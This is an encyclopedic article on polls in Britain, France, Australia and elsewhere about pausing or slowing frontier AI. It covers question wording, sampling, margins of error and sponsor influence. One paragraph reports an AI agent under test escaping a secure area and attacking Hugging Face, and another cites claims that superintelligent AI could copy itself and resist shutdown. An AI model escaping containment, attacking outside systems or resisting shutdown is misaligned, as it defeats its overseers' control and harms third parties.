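# Polling on pausing or slowing frontier AI development outside the United States

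## What the polls ask and how they are made

Polls on pausing or slowing artificial intelligence (AI) measure whether the public wants companies and governments to hold back its development, and on what terms. The policy debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones, but many pollsters write only "AI" in their questions. Such polls spread after March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Pollsters have since asked people in the United Kingdom, continental Europe, Australia, Canada and elsewhere about versions of this idea. They often do so for a sponsor, the organisation that pays for a poll and often helps write its questions.

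The results have three competing interpretations. People outside the United States may want AI slowed or stopped, or they may want safety rules and accept continued development under them. Sceptics think the answers mostly reflect how the questions are worded. What respondents read before answering and how pollsters recruited them can help readers judge between these interpretations.

### The pause letter

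The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause, immediately and for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter thus combined a pause with safety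 rules, which later pollsters often asked about separately.

The signatories asked for a pause only on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", not on AI development in general. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute added that the request did not affect products already on the market and concerned "a very small pool of actors". It suggested that a threshold for training computation could define "more powerful than GPT-4", and conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. A survey question of one or two lines can rarely include all these details.

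Little in the letter's request was specific to the United States, and many signatories worked elsewhere, including at Cambridge, Oxford, Montreal and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In Canada, Mila, the Quebec AI institute, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that its founder had signed. Wodecki (2023), in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI*, reported a six-nation survey on the pause on 7 April, sixteen days after the letter's date. Sortlist, a company that matches businesses with marketing agencies, sponsored the survey. In Britain, the subject stayed in the news when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google and spoke about the dangers of chatbots. HuffPost UK's *Majority Of Brits Think Government Must Intervene* presented a British poll that week and also mentioned the letter.

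*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a literature review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists British government surveys with AI questions going back to 2019. Campaign groups later ran polls of their own. ControlAI, which lobbies for binding limits on advanced AI, worked with the polling company YouGov on a British poll in January 2025. A TIME article, *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025), presented the poll as evidence of a gap between the public and its government.

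### Four kinds of question

In a pace question, pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, or whether it should slow down. Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar early question from a 2018 survey of 3,100 adults in Spain, which measured "preference for slowing down technological progress". The researchers were interested in automation but asked about technology as a whole. Someone who favours a slowdown in answer to a pace question has not endorsed any particular measure to bring it about.

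In a pause question, pollsters ask whether AI development should stop for a time or until a condition is met. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The sample was American, but the question shows how a pollster reduced the open letter calling for a pause to a single line. YouGov dropped the letter's GPT-4 threshold and didn't specify which kinds of AI development it meant. It introduced the question by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, but didn't mention anyone who disagreed with them. Other pollsters replace the six months with a safety condition, such as "until proven safe", which ties a pause or a release to evidence of safety. Such a pause has no end date, so a respondent who expects the proof within a year and one who expects it never to come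 can both say yes.

A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goods. An American example from July 2023, quoted by Dreksler and colleagues, asked whether government should regulate "because industry will move too quickly" or whether industry "has more expertise and should self-regulate". The first option mentions speed, but neither would stop development. A British survey described by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) made people weigh AI systems whose decisions they could understand against more accurate ones. This is a proper trade-off, but it concerns product design rather than whether frontier development should continue.

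The remaining kind is a ban on a specific type of system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) include a question YouGov put to 2,344 UK adults about prohibiting AI that could "become smarter-than-human". Public First, a British policy and polling consultancy, asked a milder question, whether "trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea". Many people think something is a bad idea without wanting a law against it, so results from the two questions should not be grouped together.

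These questions differ in which activities would stop. A halt to "AI development", taken literally, covers hospital software and spam filters along with frontier models. The 2023 letter would have stopped only the largest training runs of a few companies. A ban on superintelligence would not take away any product respondents already use, which may make it easy to support. Some pollsters ask about restricting release instead of development. An American poll of July 2023, also in the GovAI review, included a requirement that AI models be shown to be safe before release. Under such a rule, a developer could go on training during safety testing, in which the developer or an outside body checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

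The proposals differ in duration, from six months to no limit, and in who would act. The letter's signatories called on the labs first and governments second, YouGov named no actor in its one-line question, and in ControlAI's poll the regulator was the British government's AI Safety Institute. One of ControlAI's items, on "halting the quick development of superintelligence", fits two of the four kinds, since a person could favour it to stop superintelligence or only to slow it down.

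### From panel to national sample

Most of these polls use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov's British panel had more than two million adults as of 2021, according to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. For each poll, YouGov selects and invites panel members, and only they can take part, so a campaign cannot flood a poll by sharing a link. The company calls this active sampling. YouGov (2026) also describes sample matching, which is meant to produce representative samples from "non-randomly selected pools of respondents". The pollster draws a target sample from a census or a high-quality survey of the whole population, then looks for panel members who resemble the people in that sample.

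The people who answer never match the population exactly, so the pollster weights them, counting people from underrepresented groups as more than one person and people from overrepresented groups as less than one. In 2010, YouGov described its British procedure as rim weighting. The pollster adjusts the weights until the age and gender groups match official figures, then does the same for region, which slightly upsets the match on age, and then for social grade, a British classification by occupation. The cycle repeats until the sample meets all the targets at once. Pollsters can add other targets, such as party identification or newspaper readership. Weighting cannot reliably correct a difference for which there is no target. Official statistics do not record how many Britons are keen on new technology or afraid of it, and people who join online panels may be unusual in that respect.

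Researchers can instead choose addresses at random and invite people who never volunteered. Carabat, Todd and colleagues (2026) describe in *BSA 43* how NatCen did this for the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey. NatCen drew addresses at random from the Post Office's list and wrote to 23,646 of them. It invited up to two people aged 16 or over at each address to answer online or by telephone, sent up to three reminders and offered vouchers worth £10 to £20. 4,727 people responded, an estimated 11.7% of those eligible.

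This sample also needs weights. Men aged 16 to 24 made up 6.7% of the population but only 2.6% of respondents, so correcting for age and sex alone would give each of them a weight of about two and a half. The final weights ranged from 0.11 to 6.78. The advantage over a panel is that the researchers know the chance each address had of receiving a letter and can model who did not reply. But the response rate was only about one in nine, so the results rely heavily on that model.

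NatCen also recruits a standing panel from people it first reached at random. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, used that panel to study British attitudes to eight uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and to the laws and assurances that would make people more comfortable with them. None of the questions they analysed was about a pause. The British evidence on pausing comes mainly from panels that people chose to join.

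### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually move a result. At the customary 95% level of confidence the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 2,000 people and a result of 50%, this gives

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

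If a pollster repeated the poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within 2.2 points of the true figure. This margin is for a result of 50%, where it is widest, and it falls to 1.8 points at 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. Subgroups have wider margins, such as 6.2 points for 250 young adults within the same poll. The margin is also wider for the gap between two countries, because chance affects both figures. With 2,000 respondents in each country and results near 50%, it is about 3.1 points.

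The margin-of-error formula assumes a simple random sample in which everyone counts equally. Weighting reduces precision. Carabat and colleagues estimate a design effect of 1.47 for the 2025 survey, meaning that the variance of a typical estimate is 47% higher than in a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error is therefore multiplied by the square root of 1.47, which raises it from 2.2 points to 2.7. Ordinary online panels have a more basic problem, because their samples are not drawn at random. NatCen says it can "properly apply" confidence intervals to its own panel because it recruits members randomly. A margin of error published with an ordinary panel poll assumes that selection and weighting have made the sample behave like a random one.

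Even a perfect random sample would not remove other errors. By the formula, YouGov's American poll of 20,810 people has a margin of about 0.7 points. That margin does not include the effect of mentioning 1,000 technology leaders to respondents, and a larger sample would not have made the question less slanted. The margin also excludes acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center in which 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in online sources gave bogus answers that leaned positive. An error of that size can exceed the sampling margin of a 2,000-person poll.

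Sponsors' influence is harder to correct for. ControlAI states in its summary that the poll tested measures "championed by ControlAI". A sponsor can choose the topics, shape the wording and decide which results to publicise, and even good weighting corrects none of this. Dreksler and colleagues warn of cherry-picked and unpublished results, but the studies they cite on funding are mostly from medicine. How much sponsors affect the results of AI polls remains a matter of judgement, and is best judged with the full questionnaire.

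### A thin and Anglo-American record

When Dreksler and colleagues published their review in January 2025, they could draw on AI SHARE, a database led from Purdue University with roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023. Of the questions on public opinion, 31% were for people in the United States specifically, 10% for people in the United Kingdom, and fewer than 10% for people in the Global South alone. Some of this tilt arises because the database's creators gathered only English-language questions. Germany, for instance, had a monthly tracker of about a thousand respondents between 2020 and 2024, perhaps the most exhaustive and long-running the reviewers found anywhere.

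Many of the surveys used weak methods. Of the 112 whose sampling method the database records, 18% used probability samples, such as random address samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Only 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option, which matters because many people have no settled view on the subject.

There was even less on slowing or stopping AI. In the review's governance chapter, the findings about halting development or restricting the power of models come from American polls, while the British polls deal with regulation, testing and trust. The database ends in 2023, so it could include only the first months of polling after the letter.

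## The case that people outside the United States want AI slowed or stopped

Since little polling outside the United States covered slowing or stopping AI, campaign groups commissioned some themselves, and they treat the results as an instruction to governments. In *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), ControlAI announced a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate" for regulating AI. Andrea Miotti, its executive director, told TIME in 2025 that "the British public is very clear about what they want". PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that started in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause work on smarter-than-human general AI until someone has a credible plan for making it safe. Both groups think governments are well behind their publics on this.

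Some researchers who don't campaign for a pause describe a similar gap. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a philanthropy-funded study, drew on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults. Its executive summary opens with the claim that the public "has already made up its mind on AI" and raises the question of whether anyone in power is paying attention. But Daniel Stone, Diffusion.Au's executive director, warns in the study that the findings are a snapshot and that attitudes will shift.

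### Polls in the months after the letter

Europeans were wary of AI before the pause letter came out. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported that 91% of respondents in ten European countries and the United States thought AI needed careful management. A person can hold that view and still want development to continue without slowing, so the campaigners' case needs evidence from more specific questions.

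Sortlist's survey of 31 March 2023, *AI Regulation* (2023), found 66% in favour of a pause, with slightly more support among women (68%) than men (63%). It also found that 42% would be more likely to vote for a government that enforced a pause and strict regulation. But the sample was poor. Sortlist surveyed 550 of its users in the United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany, Spain, France and the United States, all of whom had read the open letter within nine days of its date, and such people are hardly typical of those countries' populations. Sortlist argued that the letter had not created the demand for a pause, because 57% of those whose view of AI it had not changed also wanted one. But they too had been interested enough to read the letter. Sortlist was also careless with its headlines. One put the share who saw recent AI developments as negative for society at 69%, when only 36% did and another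 34% saw them as neither good nor bad.

A better sample from the same spring produced a result awkward for the campaigners. On 15 and 16 April 2023 the French polling company Cluster17 questioned 2,242 adults for the magazine *Le Point*, using quotas for sex, age, occupation, type of municipality and region. Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) reported that 80% wanted to regulate the development of AI, 8% wanted to prevent it and 6% wanted to leave it free. Yet only 8% saw AI as progress for humanity, while 28% saw it as a danger and 51% as both. When the company repeated the question about regulation in February 2025, support for preventing AI had slipped to 5% and support for leaving it free had risen to 14%, according to its *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025).

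However, Cluster17 did not offer slower development as an answer. A respondent who wanted a pause had to choose between "prevent", which sounds permanent, and "regulate", which could mean almost anything. OpinionWay, another French pollster, later asked about speed in a poll for CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 42% wanted to slow AI development strongly or pause it temporarily, while 8% wanted to accelerate it. Many people who would choose "regulate" in Cluster17's question would probably also accept a slowdown. Still, 42% is less than a majority, and CeSIA has a stake in the subject.

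In Australia, the polling company Roy Morgan worked with the Campaign for AI Safety, a lobby group founded by Nik Samoylov. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 57% of 1,481 people surveyed by text message on 9–11 August thought AI created more problems than it solved, and 20% saw a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Startup Daily (2023) reported that the most common reason for the negative view was possible job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. Samoylov said the poll suggested that people wanted government regulation, and that the government had no time to delay "banning the development of dangerous AI". His call for a ban goes beyond these findings, because people who think AI creates more problems than it solves may want retraining schemes or privacy law instead.

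That dissatisfaction has grown. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported the two figures as 65% and 25%, from a survey of 3,543 people that October. Sampling error alone would rarely produce an eight-point rise between samples of these sizes. The later survey left out 16- and 17-year-olds, but they are too small a group to account for the change.

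The most direct evidence from 2023 is a British poll that YouGov conducted for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the poll, 57% favoured slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% were against. 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, with support above 70% among Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters. 60% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. Support for the treaty was higher among people who had voted to leave the EU (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%), although one might expect Leave voters to be warier of international rules.

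Campaigners reported these results slightly differently when they passed them on. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told its supporters in a newsletter that 74% thought "preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities is crucial". ControlAI's own account of that question included the word "rapidly" but not "crucial". The newsletter presented the poll as a challenge to the direction of the Bletchley summit, while activists paid for billboards in London asking for a pause. Campaigners had few other results from outside the United States to cite. In a 2024 version of PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, six of the eight entries on regulation were American and two were British.

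### The British poll of January 2025

ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll, which surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. The table shows the support ControlAI reported for each measure, beside the nearest October 2023 equivalent where one exists.

| Measure | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regime, or proof of safety before release | – | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute | – | 82% |
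| Holding companies accountable for harm from AI | 79% | 82% |
| Monitoring large computing clusters | – | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | – | 75% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | – | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 74% | 73% |
| Licensing | – | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could improve itself | – | 63% |
| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% | 60% |

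Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, as Perrigo reported in TIME.

ControlAI's summary leaves out the shares who were opposed or unsure, and it paraphrases the questions, sometimes in ways that are hard to interpret. For example, it reports the 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", whereas Perrigo describes a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The difference matters because only a rule about development could stop a company from training a model.

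The 73% is also ambiguous, because the item could describe either a halt or a slowdown. The 2023 question was about preventing AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities. If YouGov used similar words in 2025, someone content with gradual progress towards superintelligence could have said yes. Some respondents evidently did distinguish between halting quick development, which 73% supported, and a prohibition, which 60% supported, since at least 13% of the sample backed the first but not the second.

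The 60% is therefore the better measure of how many Britons would stop superintelligence altogether. It is well above half, with a sampling margin of about two points, and it matches the 2023 figure, although that question was about a treaty. Neither figure is much evidence of views on AI in general. None of ControlAI's published 2025 results concerns a slowdown of AI as a whole, so its best evidence on that remains the 57% from 2023.

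### From the polls to a law

The campaigners' argument begins with the danger of superintelligent AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that no technical means of controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans exists or is in sight. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If that is right, rules on how companies use such a system would come too late, and governments need to prevent its development.

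Proponents then cite polls to show that voters agree. ControlAI adds that they agree across party lines, so neither of Britain's two main parties would lose a meaningful share of its voters by acting. Yet the government had not acted. Perrigo writes that Labour promised new AI rules before the 2024 election and then repeatedly delayed its bill, while the prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of AI being "mainlined into the veins" of the nation to boost growth. The AI Safety Institute could test companies' models before release but could not compel changes or keep a dangerous model off the market.

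Miotti answered the worry about growth by proposing "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" that would apply only to the most powerful models. Ordinary businesses would carry on as before, and Britain would avoid anything as broad as the European Union's AI Act, which many in the industry blame for holding back European technology firms. ControlAI concludes that the government should give the institute legal powers, license advanced AI development, and prohibit superintelligence at least until someone can show how to make it safe.

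The weakest step in the case is from public agreement to political pressure, and campaigners disagree about it. In a funding appeal, PauseAI argued that policymakers face no political constituency that cares about the risk of human extinction from AI. A member of the European Parliament had told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support, which implies that favourable polls alone were not enough. PauseAI is trying to organise people who will write letters, protest and vote on the issue, but the numbers so far are small. In September 2025 its Australian branch petitioned the House of Representatives for independent safety evaluations of all future frontier systems and a treaty to pause frontier development. The petition collected 168 signatures in the thirty days it was open.

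ControlAI has had more success by lobbying legislators directly. In early 2025, sixteen signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and by July 2026 more than 125 backed its campaign, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*. About three of its staff worked on British parliamentary advocacy over that period, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), and two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cyber security bill. ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’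 AI*.

Not all of these politicians want less AI. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place, and making "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. A voter could likewise support a ban on superintelligence and hope for faster progress on other kinds of AI.

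Critics also doubt that a national ban would work. *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, a response to the 2025 poll on the technology news site BGR, accepted the case for safety checks but called a British ban futile because other countries would build smarter-than-human AI anyway. This is why campaigners want a treaty. PauseAI points to the 1982 ban on whaling and the 1987 agreement on the ozone layer as cases where smaller countries helped bring about international limits. In the 2023 ControlAI poll, 78% of Britons supported a global watchdog for AI. A British poll cannot measure how the American and Chinese governments would respond.

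### The sponsor objection

The main objection to this case is that ControlAI wrote questions about laws it wanted, paid for the polls, and published the majorities in favour. In 2023 it remarked that respondents supported every regulation the poll proposed, which a sceptic would call a sign of leading questions. Superintelligence is also easy to oppose, since the word describes a system that did not exist when YouGov asked about it and that most people know from frightening stories.

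Campaigners can reply that an established pollster did the fieldwork. This answers the cruder suspicion that ControlAI just counted its own supporters, but not the objection to its questions.

The pattern of answers in the 2023 poll is stronger evidence. Only 8% opposed a global watchdog, and the same share opposed making companies register large training runs, but 24% opposed slowing the increase in capabilities. Respondents who agreed with whatever YouGov put to them would not have produced that difference. Fear of superintelligence can't be the whole explanation either. The question about slowing, as ControlAI described it, didn't mention superintelligence, yet supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, and 70% thought government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models.

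At least one kind of AI that respondents wanted to prohibit now exists. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eighteen months earlier, 75% of British respondents had supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. The incident makes the poll question seem less far-fetched, but it also makes it unclear how much respondents meant to forbid. It is similarly unclear how much the 69% who in 2023 supported limits on AI models "that we don't currently understand" meant to restrict. ControlAI noted that such limits would already cover many products in use, which may include products that some of these respondents were using.

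American polls allow a rough check on whether sponsors influence results. AI Impacts, a research group that collected these polls on its blog, warned that several sponsors might have agendas and singled out the AI Policy Institute as an organisation that advocates caution. But the institute's poll, conducted by YouGov, found 49% for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% against, while a YouGov poll listed without a sponsor found 56% for a six-month pause on some kinds of development and 20% against. The institute's tougher wording may explain its lower figure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sponsorship, but it does show that a campaign sponsor doesn't guarantee a higher number. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, showed people messages for and against a pause on AI research before asking, and still found 51% for and 25% against.

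The campaigners' best evidence outside the United States is from Australia. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,141 people by university researchers, in which about two-thirds supported a six-month pause. In Britain, Public First found in July 2024 that only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Four in ten had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

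Other results from Public First's poll are less encouraging for the campaigners. Respondents had to choose between keeping the United Kingdom at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries such as China take the lead. They favored responsible development by only 43% to 39%, a far narrower margin than in any result ControlAI has published. Respondents also judged a list of possible AI policies. A ban on new AI research was the only one that more people called bad than good, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology-policy think tank that published results from the same poll.

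## The case that they want safety rules rather than a slowdown

Public First's respondents rejected a ban on new AI research but wanted the government to take other measures immediately. Of those surveyed, 76% would require clear labels on AI-generated content, 70% would make AI companies legally liable for harm, and 68% would make them disclose details of their models, including their safety testing. Results like these support a second interpretation of the polls, in which people outside the United States accept that AI will keep advancing and want someone to keep it safe and take responsibility when it goes wrong.

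### Using AI and wanting rules

People take this attitude to many other technologies. Airline passengers expect a regulator to certify the aircraft, and few of them want less flying. A person could use a chatbot every day, hope that AI will improve medical diagnosis, and still distrust the companies building AI.

Many Australians seem to combine these views. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults, which Talbot Mills Research conducted online on 20–28 January 2026 for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI tools at work or in their private lives, 67% thought AI was likely to raise productivity, and 61% thought it was likely to improve health outcomes. But 62% believed technology companies were probably pursuing profits at any cost, while 28% believed the companies were working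 hard on guardrails.

British polling supports the same conclusion. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 UK residents aged 16 or over on 16–22 April 2026, along with separate samples of 1,000 university students and 506 employers. The accompanying press release, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), reports that 77% of students and 46% of workers use AI at least a few times a month, and that 92% of employers use it somewhere in their organisation. Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development, had the support of 63% of students and 66% of employers, compared with 66% of the general public. This suggests that the demand for regulation does not come mainly from people who avoid AI. Students and employers were also twice as likely as the public to want companies left free, because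 far fewer of them had no opinion.

YouGov's *European Political Monthly* found that majorities of 55–73% in seven EU countries put effective regulation of AI ahead of encouraging its development. The Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy argued in the online magazine Social Europe that people want rules rather than bans, citing a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. He wrote that no technology has spread as fast as AI, and that people would not have taken it up so quickly if they saw no use in it.

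Some supporters of this interpretation also argue that rules would help AI spread. In *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, Calabrese wrote for Minderoo that clear, enforceable rules would give the government public permission to pursue the productivity gains from AI. The argument is that without trust, people will choose caution even where it slows progress. On this view, campaigners for a pause have misread the public's wish for protection as a wish to stop AI development.

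But safety rules can also slow AI development. Safety tests, licences and audits all delay a release, and a developer may have to hold back a model that fails a test. If people want rules *rather than* a slowdown, their support for rules should weaken once they learn that rules might slow AI. Questions in Public First's poll, the Australian survey and the King's study allow a rough check of this.

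### When rules would slow AI

The table shows the share of the general public that chose the answer accepting slower AI, along with the alternatives they rejected. The remaining respondents had no view.

| Survey | Answer that accepted slower AI | Share | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2024 | Slow the development of advanced AI | 40% | Keep today's pace 35%; accelerate 10% |
| Public First, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if the UK slows down and countries like China take the lead | 43% | Stay at the technological frontier 39% |
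| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | 36% | Balanced approach 53%; minimal rules 5% |
| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | Strict rules, with the balanced approach removed | 69% | Minimal rules 22% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | Regulate AI companies closely, even if development slows | 66% | Let them develop AI as fast as possible 13% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | Protect jobs, even if adoption is slower and growth weaker | 53% | Encourage adoption, even if some jobs are lost or changed 22% |
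| King's College London, April 2026 | Tax companies that replace workers with AI, even if adoption slows | 53% | No extra taxes, even if some workers lose out 21% |

Slowing was an answer in its own right only in the first row; in the others it was a possible drawback of something else, such as stricter rules or safer jobs. The last two rows concern how fast businesses adopt AI, which could slow while frontier laboratories continued at full speed.

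No pollster asked respondents to choose between strong rules at the present pace and a deliberate slowdown, which would be the best test of this interpretation. Talbot Mills came closest with its balanced approach. Still, the results do not show the hesitation that the interpretation predicts. Large majorities chose regulation over little or none, even when a slowdown was mentioned. Support was weaker where respondents could have rules with no stated drawback, or where slowing meant falling behind China.

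### The British poll of 2024

Public First, in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation, polled more than 2,000 UK adults in 2024, before the prime minister called the general election. In the question that split them 43% to 39%, choosing the responsible option meant accepting both slower development and a Chinese lead.

The wording gives respondents reasons to choose either option, since hardly anyone is against responsibility and many Britons are wary of China. A 76-year-old woman chose the frontier because, she said, China was "far too powerful as it is". She might have accepted a slowdown that China joined, but Public First didn't offer that option. A 40-year-old woman who chose the other answer would rather the technology took longer and was safe. The four-point gap is also about as large as chance alone could produce in a sample of this size, so the result is close to a tie.

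Public First did not mention China when it asked about the pace of AI development. Respondents had to consider the potential benefits and risks of advanced AI, and four times as many wanted to slow its development as wanted to accelerate it. But slightly more people (45%) wanted development to continue at its current pace or faster than wanted it to slow down. Public First reported this result alongside its questions on superintelligence, which 60% of respondents considered dangerous to try to create. If respondents had just been thinking about superintelligence, some may have been warier of speed than usual.

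The unpopularity of a research ban in the same poll is weak evidence that the public opposes a slowdown. Only 17% wanted to ban new AI research immediately, while 40% called a ban a bad idea. But 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, so at least 23% wanted slower development without an immediate research ban. A research ban would also go much further than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

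A majority of respondents (56%) agreed that policymakers should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Majorities also backed immediate action on ten specific measures, so some people evidently supported both new rules and caution about them. It is easy to agree with both views when a pollster presents them separately.

The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American policy institute whose stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". A public that was evenly divided over speed and nervous about hasty laws would suit that mission. ITIF's interest was the opposite of ControlAI's, and its summary of the poll needs checking just as much. The press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, described the 43%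 as favouring a responsible approach at the expense of speed, without mentioning that the option included letting China lead. It reported the 56% who wanted caution about new laws but left out the pace question, so journalists who relied on it would not have learned that only one Briton in ten wanted to accelerate advanced AI.

### The Australian survey

Talbot Mills offered Australians three options for regulating AI. "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" had a drawback, as did minimal rules, under which the government would act only after problems arose. The balanced option, "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation", had no drawback in its wording, so it is unsurprising that it came first.

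Talbot Mills then asked the 53% who had chosen a balanced approach which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Including these leanings raised the total for strict rules from 36% to 69%. By subtraction, about 33% of all respondents chose balance but leaned towards strict rules, and 17% chose balance but leaned towards minimal ones. The 69% includes many people with only a mild preference, so it would be wrong to present it as the share demanding strict rules. Most of the 53% would still choose strict rules over minimal ones, so it would also be wrong to present them as a group that refuses to give up any speed.

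Opinion also changed between the two waves of the survey. In August 2025, 28% of Australians had wanted strict rules and 61% a balanced approach. The first figure then rose by eight points, and if the two samples were of similar size, chance alone would seldom shift it by more than about three. The combined figure for strict rules also rose, from 64%, but the share who thought AI was being introduced too fast hardly changed, from 64% to 63%. This fits the second interpretation quite well, because a growing wish for a slowdown would probably have affected both answers.

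But the complaint that AI is moving too fast is widespread enough to be a problem for this argument. Only 30% of respondents thought AI was being introduced at about the right pace. Even among people who used AI tools, 52% said it was moving too fast, compared with 80% of people who did not, so people can evidently use a product and still want its makers to slow down. It is less clear what these respondents wanted done about the speed, because Talbot Mills asked about the *introduction* of AI, and someone annoyed by their bank's new chatbot may have no opinion on frontier laboratories.

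Minderoo concluded that Australians "don't want to pull the handbrake on innovation", but Talbot Mills had not asked them whether they did. The closest result is that over a third would accept slower innovation to get strict rules, even when offered an alternative with no drawbacks. Minderoo also stated that most Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but the figure was 46%, with 33% thinking the opposite.

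Although Minderoo campaigns for AI safety, it had reasons to play down public alarm. Australia's National AI Plan aims to expand the country's AI industry, and ministers who want growth are more likely to listen to a campaign that presents safety rules as a way of getting it. Minderoo could then use the rise in support for strict rules to argue that the government should act soon. Its more moderate reading of public opinion is as useful to Minderoo as ControlAI's reading is to ControlAI.

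### Two readings of the King's survey

Elena Simperl, a computer scientist who directs the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in the university's press release that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI". She said people were asking for AI to be done better and wanted more of these tools.

The answers to King's own question on regulation are hard to reconcile with this. Opinium asked respondents which of two statements, if either, was closer to their view. The first was that AI companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible to drive innovation, "even if that risks unintended harm". The second was that they should be closely regulated to minimise such harm, "even if that slows down development and innovation". Respondents chose the second by five to one.

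Simperl could fairly reply that accepting a slowdown is different from asking for one. The words "even if" present slower development as a possible side effect, which supporters of regulation may regret or not believe in. The first statement was also so extreme that people content with moderate rules and the present pace could only choose regulation or "don't know", so the 66% probably includes people who would dislike a real slowdown. Simperl was right in the narrow sense that nobody in the survey asked for a slowdown, but Opinium included no question that let them ask for one. Its closest question suggests that most people would accept slower AI development in return for less harm.

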